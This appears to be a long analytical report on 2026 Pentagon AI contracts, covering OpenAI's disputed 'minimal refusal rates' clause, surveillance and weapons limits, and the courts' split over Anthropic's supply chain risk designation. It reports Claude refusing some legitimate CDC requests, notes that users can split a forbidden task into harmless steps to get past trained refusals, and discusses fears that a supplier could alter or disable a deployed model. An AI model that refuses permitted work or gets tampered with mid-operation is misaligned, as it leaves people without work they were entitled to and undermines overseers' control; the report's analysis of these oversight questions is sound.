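OpenAI has published some of the wording of its Pentagon contract, mainly the limits on use, and revised that wording within days. On 3 March, SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI revises Pentagon contract to address surveillance concerns* (2026) cited an Axios report that the parties had not yet formally signed the revision. The document of 27 February may therefore not be the final version.

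When a company publishes only parts of a contract, outsiders have to rely on its description of the rest. OpenAI said that Pentagon intelligence agencies would not use its services. Brad Carson, a former under secretary of the Army, told The Intercept (2026) in March that he did not believe the contract contained that provision, since it would seem to rule out intelligence analysis in the war with Iran. Carson co-founded a political group that Anthropic partly funds, and he based his argument on what would make military sense. He may be wrong, but readers cannot check without the full text.

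### The dispute over "minimal refusal rates"

AI models refuse some requests because of their training or the filters around them. For example, the public version of ChatGPT declines to help rank targets for drone strikes. In September, The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* reported that the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for models that would rarely refuse requests.

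A version of OpenAI's agreement labelled P00003 requires the company, among other things, to test and refine "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that "have minimal refusal rates". It does not state which requests the models should stop refusing or what rate would count as minimal. In a separate document signed by both OpenAI and the government on 6 February 2026, OpenAI agreed to the contents of an expanded P00003.

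The parties dispute whether the released text is the one they signed. The Intercept had asked the Pentagon only for final, signed contracts, not drafts, and none of the documents it received is marked as a draft. The Justice Department lawyer representing the Pentagon in the lawsuit confirmed to The Intercept that the released text was the signed version. Hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI, the lawyer told the outlet to disregard the confirmation because the Pentagon needed more time to investigate.

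Trevor Tiedeman, a special assistant at the Pentagon, then contacted The Intercept. He suggested the document might be a draft, but said he was unsure what it was or why the Pentagon had released it. He promised a full explanation but later stopped answering. Days later, the lawyer said the document "was not the final version" and that the correct one would follow, but gave no definite date. The correct version had not arrived when The Intercept published its article.

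OpenAI's spokesperson, Nate Evans, said that the company "has never agreed" to such language. He said the text appeared to be an early Pentagon draft, and that the Pentagon removed the phrase after OpenAI rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson, Jacob Bliss, said that the phrase is not in "any active Department of War contract with OpenAI". The Intercept discloses in the article that it has been suing OpenAI over copyright since 2024. The lawsuit is a reason to be careful with the outlet's interpretation, but the wording of the document and the lawyer's reversal are matters of record.

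The Pentagon very likely wanted models that seldom refuse, because OpenAI's own denial attributes the phrase to the Pentagon. It is unclear whether OpenAI ever accepted the phrase. The signature of 6 February suggests that it did if P00003 had only one text, but a draft and a final version can carry the same number. The lawyer may have reversed position because the government was trying to limit the damage, or because OpenAI, which would know which text it had signed, pointed out a real mistake.

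OpenAI's denial covers every contract it has ever signed, while the Pentagon's covers only active ones. The Pentagon's would therefore be true even if an earlier version, since replaced, had contained the phrase. Neither denial settles whether OpenAI is building models that refuse less often for the military, because the parties could have deleted the phrase and kept much the same product. The amendment of 27 February still has the heading about mission models, but all the text under it is blacked out.

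Khlaaf thinks "minimal refusal" probably means the model has few or no safeguards, which goes further than the text does. An intelligence analyst may need a summary of a report on nerve gas that the public version would refuse to give, and a model could provide it while still refusing other requests. But the definition does not list anything the model should still refuse, so her reading is possible.

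### The eight agreements of May 2026

Even less is public about the Department of War's eight agreements for classified networks, announced on 1 May 2026. The department said it would deploy the firms' technology on these networks for "lawful operational use" (Martin, 2026, *Pentagon inks deals with AI giants, but not Anthropic*).

That phrase comes from a press statement, and the contracts may be more specific. OpenAI says its signed agreement forbids mass domestic surveillance and certain other uses. If so, the phrase describes at least one contract that includes limits set by the supplier, and may also describe others that include none.

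Martin's report gives no prices, durations or contract terms. SiliconANGLE (2026) pointed out that the products covered are also unclear. NVIDIA's agreement could concern its chips, its development tools or the language models it has released. SpaceX had only become a supplier of language models earlier that year, when it merged with xAI.

Some of the eight firms already had contracts when the Pentagon made the announcement. The Intercept reports that OpenAI, Google and xAI had quickly reached deals covering classified networks after Anthropic refused, and OpenAI's deal was two months old by the time of the announcement.

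Some of this secrecy has a good reason. If an adversary knew which model searches satellite images on a secret network, it could look for ways to disguise its vehicles from that model. It is harder to see how an adversary would benefit from knowing what a contract costs, when it ends or which party is responsible for oversight.

The table below shows what was public after the September release. The Intercept does not say which of the four 2025 firms' papers contain the redacted additions.

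| Supplier | Public | Redacted | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Purpose, $200 million ceiling and shared clauses of the 2025 agreement | Parts of the 2025 papers | Full wording of the classified-network terms it refused |
| Google | The same, plus its seminars and briefings on adversaries; named in May 2026 | Parts of the 2025 papers | Terms for classified networks, including any on oversight |
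| OpenAI | The same basic terms; engineers placed with military units; excerpts that OpenAI published; the disputed P00003; named in May 2026 | All of "System Oversight" and the text on mission models in the February amendment | The signed text of P00003; whether the parties signed the March revision |
| xAI, now part of SpaceX | The same basic terms, apparently recorded under "AIQ Phase LLC"; SpaceX named in May 2026 | Parts of the 2025 papers | Terms for classified networks, including any on oversight |
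| NVIDIA | Named in May 2026, with the networks and a general purpose | No contract released | Contract text and price; whether it covers models, tools or both |
| Microsoft, Amazon Web Services, Oracle, Reflection | Named in May 2026, with the networks and a general purpose | No contracts released | Contract texts, prices and products |

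## Can a supplier limit what a military does with its model?

Until 2024, OpenAI's terms of service banned "military and warfare" uses of its models. In 2025 Google dropped its pledge not to use AI for surveillance or for technologies whose main purpose is to injure people, as The Intercept recounts. Both companies now sell to the Pentagon, and the argument is about which military uses, if any, a supplier may still rule out.

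The Pentagon holds that only the law should limit how it uses a model, so its "all lawful uses" clause excludes both moral and technical objections from a supplier, according to *How OpenAI got comfortable with the Pentagon using ChatGPT* (Albergotti, 2026). *A Tale of Three Contracts*, by the blogger thezvi, says that Anthropic's original contract had no such clause and that wording this explicit is unusual in defence contracts. The Pentagon asked for the clause later, so Anthropic was resisting a change to its existing terms.

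### What each company asked for

Anthropic wanted its contract to exclude mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He wrote that fully autonomous weapons, which "take humans out of the loop entirely", might one day prove critical to national defence, but that today's frontier models are not reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon had not accepted his offer to work with it on making the models more reliable.

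A week later, Amodei (2026) added in *Where things stand with the Department of War* that both exceptions concern "high-level usage areas" and that operational decisions belong to the military. So Anthropic would, for example, refuse to supply a weapon that picks its own targets, but would not ask to approve a particular air strike.

Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, describes Anthropic's terms as much broader. In a CNBC interview on 20 November 2026, quoted in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), he said they also prohibit battlefield management and weapons development. That would be a serious obstacle, since many of the Pentagon's contractors build weapons. But his description is hard to reconcile with the military's use of Claude inside Maven during the war with Iran. Michael may have meant Anthropic's standard usage policy, or a version of the terms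 from the negotiations.

OpenAI accepted the Pentagon's formula and added limits. The contract wording it published on 28 February lets the Pentagon use the system "for all lawful purposes", but the company also named three red lines: mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

The contract's limit on weapons is narrower than the red line. It forbids the military to let the system "independently direct" autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog post written in consultation with a national security lawyer, found that no act of Congress deals specifically with autonomous weapons. Only Pentagon policy does, mainly Directive 3000.09, and the Pentagon can rewrite that policy itself.

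OpenAI replies that the contract refers to laws and policies "as they exist today", so later changes cannot loosen it. But in the published text, only the directive has a recent date, which appears in a sentence about testing. The sentence about human control mentions "Department policy" without a date. Another part of the contract may fix the date, but OpenAI has not published any such part.

In July 2026 OpenAI published principles for its work with national security agencies. These also leave room for targeting uses, which are "not categorically disallowed" but need closer review. A person does not have to approve each action of a system, as long as people have decided what type of target it may engage, where and for how long. An officer could presumably authorise drones to attack radar vehicles in one valley for two hours and let the software choose each vehicle. Most people would call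 that an autonomous weapon, yet OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026), which accompanied the principles, repeats that the contract allows no use of its technology to direct autonomous weapons. The two statements are consistent only if "direct" or "autonomous" has an unusually narrow meaning, and OpenAI has not defined either word.

Google's terms for classified work are known through a report by The Information, a technology news site. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes the main passage. It lists mass surveillance inside the United States and autonomous weapons as purposes for which Google's AI is not meant and "should not be used", and the words "without appropriate human oversight and control" follow the mention of weapons. In a contract, "should not" is weaker than "shall not". The agreement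 also denies Google any right to "control or veto" lawful operational decisions. In a statement carried by 9to5Google, Google repeats its commitment to the view that AI should not be used for those two purposes without human oversight, but does not claim any power to prevent such use.

xAI accepted the "all lawful uses" clause too. Albergotti reports that both it and Google even removed some restrictions from their models, and he mentions no limit that xAI kept. The Decoder's *Eight tech giants sign Pentagon deals to build an "AI-first fighting force* presumes that the other seven firms in the May announcement accepted the same terms as OpenAI. The reported wording of Google's contract makes that doubtful, at least in Google's case.

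The administration had accused Anthropic of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations. Tech Policy Press asks why it then accepted much the same restrictions from OpenAI. The wording is probably part of the reason. OpenAI's limit on weapons refers to rules that already bind the Pentagon, so the Pentagon gave up little by agreeing to it. Hostility to Anthropic probably mattered too. A federal judge found in August that the government had wanted to make a public example of the company.

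### OpenAI's surveillance clause, word by word

OpenAI's first published text on surveillance forbade only "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' "private information". On 2 March 2026 the company announced two more sentences. Under the first, the system "shall not be intentionally used for domestic surveillance of U.S. persons and nationals". It begins "Consistent with applicable laws" and names the Fourth Amendment (which bars unreasonable searches), the National Security Act of 1947 and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978. Under the second, "the Department understands this limitation to prohibit" deliberate tracking, surveillance or monitoring, including with personal data bought from companies.

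The word "intentionally" covers an analyst who sets out to follow an American, but not surveillance that happens as a by-product of something else, and probably not carelessness. This gap can matter a great deal. FISA, for example, forbids American intelligence agencies to target Americans intentionally under its programme for surveillance of foreigners abroad. The agencies still collect many Americans' messages, because Americans write to the targeted foreigners, and they have searched the collected messages for Americans by name.

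"Consistent with applicable laws" may just mean that the ban is compatible with those laws, or it may define the ban, in which case the contract allows any surveillance that those laws allow. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, warns that the government does not believe the phrase means "no domestic surveillance" and has long taken a lax view of what the law permits. The sentence about bought data is the best argument for the first, stricter meaning, because the law largely permits such purchases and the sentence would be pointless if it only repeated the law. But the sentence is written as a record of what the Pentagon "understands", and a plain prohibition would be stronger.

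FISA defines "U.S. persons" as citizens, permanent residents, American companies and some associations. "Nationals" adds a small group, mostly people from American Samoa. If the contract follows FISA, the clause does not cover foreign students, workers on temporary visas, tourists or people without legal status, even while they are in the United States. OpenAI's July principles cover everyone within a government's jurisdiction, but in them OpenAI opposes only "unauthorized or unconstrained" monitoring. They are also company policy, which OpenAI can revise without the Pentagon's consent.

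### An example: buying location data

Many phone apps record where their users go, and data brokers sell the records. Samir Jain of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, told Fortune (2026) that US authorities can legally buy such data in bulk and have AI analyse it, even if the effect is mass surveillance.

Suppose a Pentagon security office buys a year of location records for every phone in Chicago. It asks a model which phones visited a foreign consulate and where each one is usually kept overnight. The records contain no names, but the overnight location is normally the owner's home, so the owner is easy to identify. Most of the visitors are Americans applying for visas. If the office instead asks only for visitors who are foreigners on temporary visas, the model still has to search the same records to find them.

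| Terms | List every visitor | List only foreigners on temporary visas |
|---|---|---|
| US law alone | Allowed, on Jain's account | Allowed |
| Anthropic's exception | Forbidden | Probably forbidden, as the model still searches everyone's movements |
| OpenAI, February text | Probably allowed | Probably allowed |
| OpenAI, March clause | Forbidden on a plain reading | Probably allowed |
| Google, as reported | Contrary to the stated intention, but Google has no veto | The same |
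| xAI, as reported | Allowed | Allowed |

Under OpenAI's February text, the office could argue that openly sold data isn't "private" and that a search with a stated purpose isn't "unconstrained". The March clause closes most of this loophole. The office would now have to claim that a single list is not "tracking", or that it intended to find spies, not to watch Americans. Both arguments are weak, though weak arguments sometimes succeed.

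Google's wording also leaves unclear whether the phrase "without appropriate human oversight and control" applies only to weapons or also to surveillance. If it applies to both, the terms would permit the search as long as an officer supervised it.

Anthropic's exception is the clearest for this case, because Amodei named the purchase of Americans' movement records as a reason for it. He supports lawful counterintelligence, so a search for one suspected spy's phone would presumably be acceptable, but Anthropic has not said how many phones a search must cover before it becomes "mass" surveillance.

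### Technical limits

OpenAI relies on four kinds of control. It argues that its technical controls make its red lines easier to enforce than a usage policy would, and says other developers rely mainly on usage policies. In a leaked memo quoted by The Decoder, however, Amodei dismissed OpenAI's contract as "80% safety theater".

Developers train refusals into a model by rewarding it, over many examples, for declining certain requests. These refusals remain in the model even when it runs on networks that the developer cannot reach. But a model can assess a request only from the text and data it receives. If someone asks it to group 40,000 numbered devices by where they are overnight, the data may not show whether the devices are phones or delivery vans. A user can also split a forbidden task into harmless steps.

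Refusals can also block legitimate work. The appeals court that upheld one of the government's designations of Anthropic cited tasks that Claude had supposedly refused, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an account of the ruling by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

Filters, also called classifiers, are separate programs that check what goes into a model and what comes out. Control over them is important because whoever operates them can change them without retraining the model. OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its filters and other safeguards, and will run and update them itself. Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) contrasts this with Google's agreement to adjust its own at the government's request. If one of OpenAI's filters blocked a lawful use,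 the Pentagon could cite "all lawful purposes" and OpenAI could cite its discretion. The published extracts do not show which would prevail.

Under cloud-only hosting, the model runs in data centres, and OpenAI does not install it on drones, vehicles or other devices in the field. OpenAI argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. This is true of a drone that must keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio, but a drone with a working link could send pictures to a data centre and receive a target back, if the delay is acceptable. Cloud hosting also does not prevent surveillance, since analysts would search location records in a data centre anyway.

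The cleared engineers and safety researchers OpenAI has promised can notice things a filter cannot, such as the purpose of a project. But a small team cannot read the requests of thousands of users, and a security clearance does not by itself entitle anyone to see a particular operation. OpenAI has not explained whether these employees could stop a use they objected to.

### What a supplier can see on a classified network

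Anthropic told the courts that once Claude is running on the Pentagon's classified systems, it cannot see how the military uses the model and has no "kill switch", according to a filing described in Axios' *Anthropic* (2026). Thiyagu Ramasamy, who heads its public-sector business, wrote that Anthropic has never been able to make Claude stop working or alter its functions, as quoted in AI News' *Anthropic Denies It Could Sabotage AI Tools During War* (2026). The company had an interest in arguing this, because the government had accused it of being able to tamper with its tools during a war. But the government later dropped the claim that Anthropic could manipulate the model after deployment, and the appeals court relied instead on the fact that Anthropic trains the model and could in theory send updates.

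A supplier in Anthropic's position can therefore influence a model before it is installed and again whenever it provides a new version. In between, it cannot check whether the military is following the contract. This helped Anthropic answer the charge of sabotage, but it also weakens the bans the company fought for, since it would probably learn of a violation only from a whistleblower or a journalist. Microsoft, for example, withdrew services from an Israeli military unit in 2025 after newspaper reports.

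OpenAI claims a stronger position, saying in February that its set-up would let it "independently verify" that nobody crosses the red lines. That could work if its own security-cleared staff run the service and can read its usage records. In its July principles, however, OpenAI accepts that in highly sensitive settings its "visibility may appropriately be limited". Limited visibility would prevent full verification, so the February promise was either too strong or meant for only some of the networks.

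OpenAI says it could terminate the contract if the government broke the terms. Federal contractors usually cannot terminate a contract just because the government is at fault, and it is not publicly known whether OpenAI negotiated a broader right. OpenAI would also have to win an argument about what "intentionally" means, possibly with evidence it could not show in open court.

### When employees object

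Protest helped to change OpenAI's terms. After the February announcement, employees publicly questioned the deal, and some users cancelled their accounts and moved to Claude, which rose to first place in Apple's App Store, The Decoder reports. The new surveillance clause followed within days. In a message quoted by Axios' *Scoop* (2026), Altman admitted that the deal had "looked opportunistic and sloppy". The influence of employees is hard to separate from that of paying customers. The added sentences deal only with surveillance, so the weapons wording is unchanged.

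Google employees had less success than in 2018, when their protests led the company to leave Project Maven. Alex Turner, a research scientist at its DeepMind unit, wrote that he had "spent the last 2 months trying to prevent" the classified deal, according to Fortune (2026), but Google signed it. In February the company had withdrawn from a $100 million Pentagon competition to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, reported by Tom's Hardware. Such a review can reject a project that is plainly about weapons, but it is less useful for a general-purpose model because the customer chooses the projects after the sale.

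Employees also disagree among themselves. Albergotti reports that some at OpenAI wanted the military to have ChatGPT so that Grok would not gain an advantage.

### Who should decide?

The government's case is about accountability. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law or cut a budget, but neither can dismiss the head of an AI company. If a strike goes wrong, officers and officials answer for it. Albergotti argues that AI firms are unlikely to accept responsibility for military outcomes, and that those who bear the responsibility will probably have to set the rules. The case is also practical, because a commander who plans an operation around a tool needs to know that it will work and that its maker won't object partway through.

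Some critics of military AI share part of this view. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, who wants stricter safeguards, told The Intercept that she worries about private corporations making wartime decisions that are "ultimately state obligations". OpenAI wrote in July that companies should help inform such decisions and "not make them alone".

The argument is convincing for decisions about particular operations, and Anthropic accepts it. It is weaker against a restriction both sides know about before signing. A company that declines to sell something for a certain use does not command anyone, and the Pentagon can buy from another firm, as it did. The refusal would amount to a veto only if no other supplier had a good enough model. Accountability also depends on people being able to find out what the government is doing, which is difficult when it blacks out much of the contracts.

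The Pentagon accepts some contractual limits on a model, and its disagreement with Anthropic was over who chooses them. In October 2026 the Pentagon issued standard contract language on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" that gives a supplier 15 business days to respond to a notice that a model's output appears to break these principles. MeriTalk's *DOD Sets Contract Requirements for Procuring ‘Unbiased’ AI* describes the guidance, which also lets officials ask about a model's safeguards.

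Supporters of supplier limits reply that the law has gaps. Congress wrote most of the surveillance laws before software could combine millions of scattered records into a profile of each person. For autonomous weapons, "lawful" mostly means whatever Pentagon policy permits, so the customer sets its own limit. But a gap in the law doesn't show that a company should fill it. Congress has known about the trade in location data for years and has not banned it. Another company might use the same freedom to forbid something that most voters want their military to do. A contractual ban also covers only one firm's model, so the office in Chicago could run its search on Grok instead.

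The other argument for supplier limits is that a developer knows where its model is unreliable. It has seen the model fail in ways that a buyer may not have thought to test. The Pentagon, however, knows more about the conditions of use and can test models before deploying them. Often the developer could share its test results with a warning. A ban adds protection only when the customer would ignore the warning, and then it protects soldiers and civilians who have no say in the contract. This is a good reason to keep today's models out of fully autonomous weapons. That restriction should end once the models are reliable enough, but Amodei's statement does not specify what evidence would show that.

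The ban on mass surveillance depends on a political judgement about privacy, not on doubts about reliability, because a more reliable model would make such surveillance more effective. Elected governments have the best claim to make that judgement. The case for Anthropic's position is that Congress has not yet done so for AI, and that in the meantime a narrow, public restriction does less damage than a surveillance system that would be hard to dismantle. A statute would bind the Pentagon whichever supplier it used. OpenAI says it supports legislation on both domestic surveillance and autonomous weapons, but Axios described Congress in April as stalled on military AI.

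## What can a government do to a supplier that refuses its terms?

A government that dislikes a supplier's terms can buy from someone else. The Pentagon did so after Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The administration also threatened to compel the company to supply Claude, ordered every federal agency to stop using it, and told defence contractors to end all business with Anthropic. Hegseth then signed two supply chain risk designations, which let the government keep a supplier's products out of defence contracts. One federal court has struck down the first designation, and another has upheld the second.

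### The failed negotiation

Much of what outsiders know about the dispute comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The ruling, by Judge Rita Lin, rests mainly on undisputed facts. Anthropic's two bans had applied to the Pentagon's use of Claude from the beginning, and no official had recorded a security concern about them. While the bans were in force, the Pentagon cleared the company for top secret work after 18 months of vetting.

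In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to GenAI.mil, and the Pentagon asked for an "all lawful uses" clause. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions. From December to early March, Amodei and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, exchanged draft wording by email. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if they could not agree.

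Michael's best evidence that Anthropic wanted a say in operations is a meeting on 4 December. He says the company's leaders told him there that the Pentagon would have to call them in real time to get an exception to one of the bans. Anthropic may have meant this as a concession, since a ban without exceptions is stricter. But an officer would hear it as having to ask a company for permission in the middle of an attack.

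On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He called Claude's capabilities "exquisite" and Anthropic's concerns "understandable", but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The Act is a Cold War law that gives the president powers over private industry for national defence. Anthropic's head of policy, Sarah Heck, described these threats to the court, and the government did not dispute her account. The measures that followed did not include the Defense Production Act.

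Lin thought the two threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as essential to national security and the other as a danger to it. But a product can be both, because the more a military depends on a tool, the more harm it suffers if the tool fails or its maker withdraws it.

### The ban, the boycott and the designations

Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump used his social media platform, Truth Social, to order every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology at once, but the Pentagon and some others had six months to phase it out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful in that period.

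Hegseth posted his own order on X a little over an hour later. He directed the Pentagon to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred anyone who did business with the military from any commercial activity with the company. Taken literally, the order would prevent even a caterer for an Army base from using Claude.

Agencies with no role in warfare complied quickly. The federal personnel office blocked Claude, the housing finance regulator ended all use of it, and an internal State Department message told staff to "strip them out as a sub[contractor]".

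The Pentagon prepared its formal justification after the announcement. Michael wrote a four-page risk memo on 2 March, Hegseth made the designations on 3 March, and Anthropic received the notices on 4 March. That morning, Michael emailed Amodei about their latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here," but they did not reach a deal.

### Two statutes and two courts

Hegseth had used two separate laws. Congress requires challenges under the second to go straight to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*). Anthropic therefore filed two cases on 9 March, one in that court and one in California.

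| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Background | A response to fears in 2010 about attacks on military systems | Part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA) |
| Who may exclude a supplier | The Pentagon | Any executive agency |
| Who can create the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What the risk is | That the adversary "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a system | That the person "may sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" a product |
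| Where Anthropic sued | Federal district court in California | D.C. Circuit |
| Ruling | 27 August 2026: designation unlawful, permanent injunction | 25 September 2026: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

The early orders favoured the same sides as the final rulings. On 26 March Lin suspended the measures before her. On 8 April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the § 4713 designation. Its judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against the prospect of courts managing the military's AI supply during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

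Lin held that § 3252 covers hidden, hostile acts. Congress was worried about counterfeit parts and malicious code, and the Pentagon's 2012 instructions described the danger as sabotage by foreign intelligence services, terrorists or "other hostile elements". A company that openly insists on contract terms does not fit that description. The government had no articulable reason to suspect that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, so the designation failed even though courts defer to officials on national security.

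Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the D.C. Circuit's majority opinion, joined by Judge Neomi Rao. He read "manipulate" neutrally, as meaning to "arrange, operate, or control", a definition that The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* takes from Anthropic's petition. This reading makes a supplier's motives irrelevant, so the majority could accept that Anthropic had no bad motive and still uphold its exclusion. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She thought § 4713 also required malicious intent, according to the law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

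Both readings of "manipulate" are reasonable. The word comes at the end of a list that begins with sabotage, and judges often interpret a general term in light of the specific ones before it, which supports Henderson. But Congress attached "maliciously" to only one item on the list, and it chose "any person" in 2018, when an existing law already used "adversary". Both choices support the majority, though "any person" only widens who can create a risk and doesn't settle what they must do to create one.

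### Is Claude itself a risk?

The appeals court's majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude was a risk. Stanciuc (2026), in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*, reports that Anthropic trains restrictions into the model and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked. The Pentagon feared that a refusal during an operation could lead to deaths.

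The main example appears to be one that Lin also examined. In 2025 Claude refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the federal public health agency, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem. The agency was using the ordinary commercial model instead of Claude Gov, the version for national security users, so the incident is poor evidence of how often Claude Gov would refuse an officer's request.

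The two courts also differed in how they read Anthropic's response to the use of Claude in a military operation. Michael said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use while talking to a software vendor. Steptoe reports that the majority in one court took Anthropic to have claimed a breach of its terms. According to the California record, nobody had established what the executive was worried about, and Anthropic did nothing to stop the use. Amodei told the Pentagon he had no objection. Even Michael's memo described the use as "clearly permitted" under the existing contract.

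Michael warned in his memo, and again in a court declaration on 17 March, that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a military operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. To change a deployed model, Anthropic has to train a replacement, which the Pentagon and cloud providers test before the Pentagon installs it.

Lin thought this left a risk common to all opaque AI models. The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model and relied on its loss of trust in Anthropic. The majority thought Anthropic's control before deployment was enough, because the way the company trains Claude could limit what the military can do with the model later. The legal publisher Mondaq concludes that ordinary training, safety guardrails and even contractual limits on use can now count as manipulation if they threaten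 to deny the government something it needs.

The majority is right that testing cannot rule out every refusal, since testers might try thousands of questions about air defence and still miss the one that an officer types in a crisis. The same is true of ChatGPT and Gemini, whose makers also train them to refuse some requests. Unlike their makers, Anthropic had refused the clause, which gave the Pentagon some reason to think that it might also train Claude to enforce its bans. But Anthropic had openly put its limits in the contract and offered to leave, which one would not expect a saboteur to do.

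### The steps the Pentagon skipped

Before using § 3252, the secretary must determine in writing that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. He must also tell Congress which alternatives he considered and why they would not work. Hegseth sent congressional committees six identical letters that stated the conclusion but discussed no alternatives. Pentagon rules also require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence. Michael wrote it instead, although he was negotiating with Anthropic at the time. He explained that a 2025 reorganisation had given his office the job.

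Lin also held that the government violated Anthropic's Fifth Amendment right to due process by acting before the company had a chance to respond. Anthropic could easily have corrected the claim about remote control, the main danger in Michael's memo. Lin acknowledged that the government may sometimes act first, for example to freeze a terrorist group's money before the group can move it, but it had shown no such urgency here.

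The Pentagon also did not follow Section 4713's separate notice requirements. The majority called this a harmless error because an earlier response from Anthropic would not have changed Hegseth's mind. It also cited the war with Iran, which began the day after the public announcements, and noted that Anthropic could respond afterwards, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

Under the harmless-error argument, the more firmly an official has decided in advance, the less he needs to listen to the company he is about to exclude. Urgency is a better argument, because officials were preparing for a war. But Hegseth planned to keep using Claude for up to six months, which probably left time to send the company a letter and read its reply. The delay doesn't prove that he saw no risk, because a sudden removal might have been dangerous.

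### Punishment for speech or a failed contract?

Both courts agreed that the First Amendment protected Anthropic's public statements and that the government then harmed the company, but they disagreed about whether it did so because of those statements.

Lin found that they were. Hegseth accused Anthropic of "arrogance" and "corporate virtue-signaling", and Trump called it a "RADICAL LEFT, WOKE COMPANY". Michael's memo listed the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" as one reason its risk level had risen. The record contained no discussion of a supply chain risk until the dispute became public. Officials continued to seek Anthropic's cooperation even after the designation. In April the White House discussed working with the company on Mythos, a newer model, which makes it harder to believe that officials feared sabotage.

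The majority saw "no causal connection" between Anthropic's advocacy and the designation. In its view, the Pentagon acted because the company had refused a contract term the Pentagon considered essential. Some of the evidence supports this. Amodei had written about AI safety for years without penalty. Lin stressed that the measures came a day after Amodei's public refusal, but Hegseth had set the deadline two days before that refusal, so the timing is weaker evidence of a causal connection than it seems.

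The contract explanation also has a weakness, because the government told Lin that Anthropic could secretly alter the model in advance, whatever rights the contract gave the Pentagon. If that was the real worry, signing the clause would not have removed it. Yet Michael was still trying to get the company to sign after the designation.

The courts may have differed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin also ruled on the posts by Trump and Hegseth, while the D.C. Circuit ruled on the § 4713 designation. A judge could consistently find that boycotting the whole company was punishment but excluding it from Pentagon contracts was not. But the same officials took all these steps within a few days, on much the same record. Lin's explanation accounts better for the insults, the breadth of the ban and the hurried paperwork, though the company's refusal of the clause was probably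 also a cause.

Lin's ruling does not oblige the Pentagon to buy Claude or stop it from lawfully ending its contracts with Anthropic. The government admitted that no statute authorised Hegseth's demand that contractors boycott Anthropic. Lin blocked agencies from carrying out Trump's order because it was retaliation, but she rejected Anthropic's separate argument that Trump had no power to issue it. A president with a different motive might therefore be able to issue a similar order.

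### The request for a rehearing

On 13 October Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit to reconsider its ruling, either before the same three judges or before the full court (en banc). Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. According to The Vanguard USA, Anthropic also argues that the majority turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that can be used against any contractor, excused the missing notice, and ignored plain evidence of retaliation.

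A week later, the former CIA director Leon Panetta, other former security officials and a group of Catholic theologians filed briefs supporting Anthropic, according to *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). The administration replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026). That is hard to accept, because the meaning of "manipulate" affects every company that sells software to the government.

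The full court had not ruled on the petition by 20 November. Such petitions usually fail, but in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects this one to succeed because the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. In California, the government had appealed Lin's temporary March order to the Ninth Circuit, which paused the appeal until the D.C. Circuit ruled. If the Ninth Circuit agrees with Lin about retaliation and the D.C. Circuit's ruling stands, two appeals courts will have explained the same events in opposite ways, strengthening the case for Supreme Court review.

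### What contractors must do

The first effects came before either court had ruled. More than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with questions and doubts, and one partner replaced Claude with a competitor's model for a non-defence contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full set of measures would cost it between half and all of its defence-related revenue, and billions of dollars in 2026.

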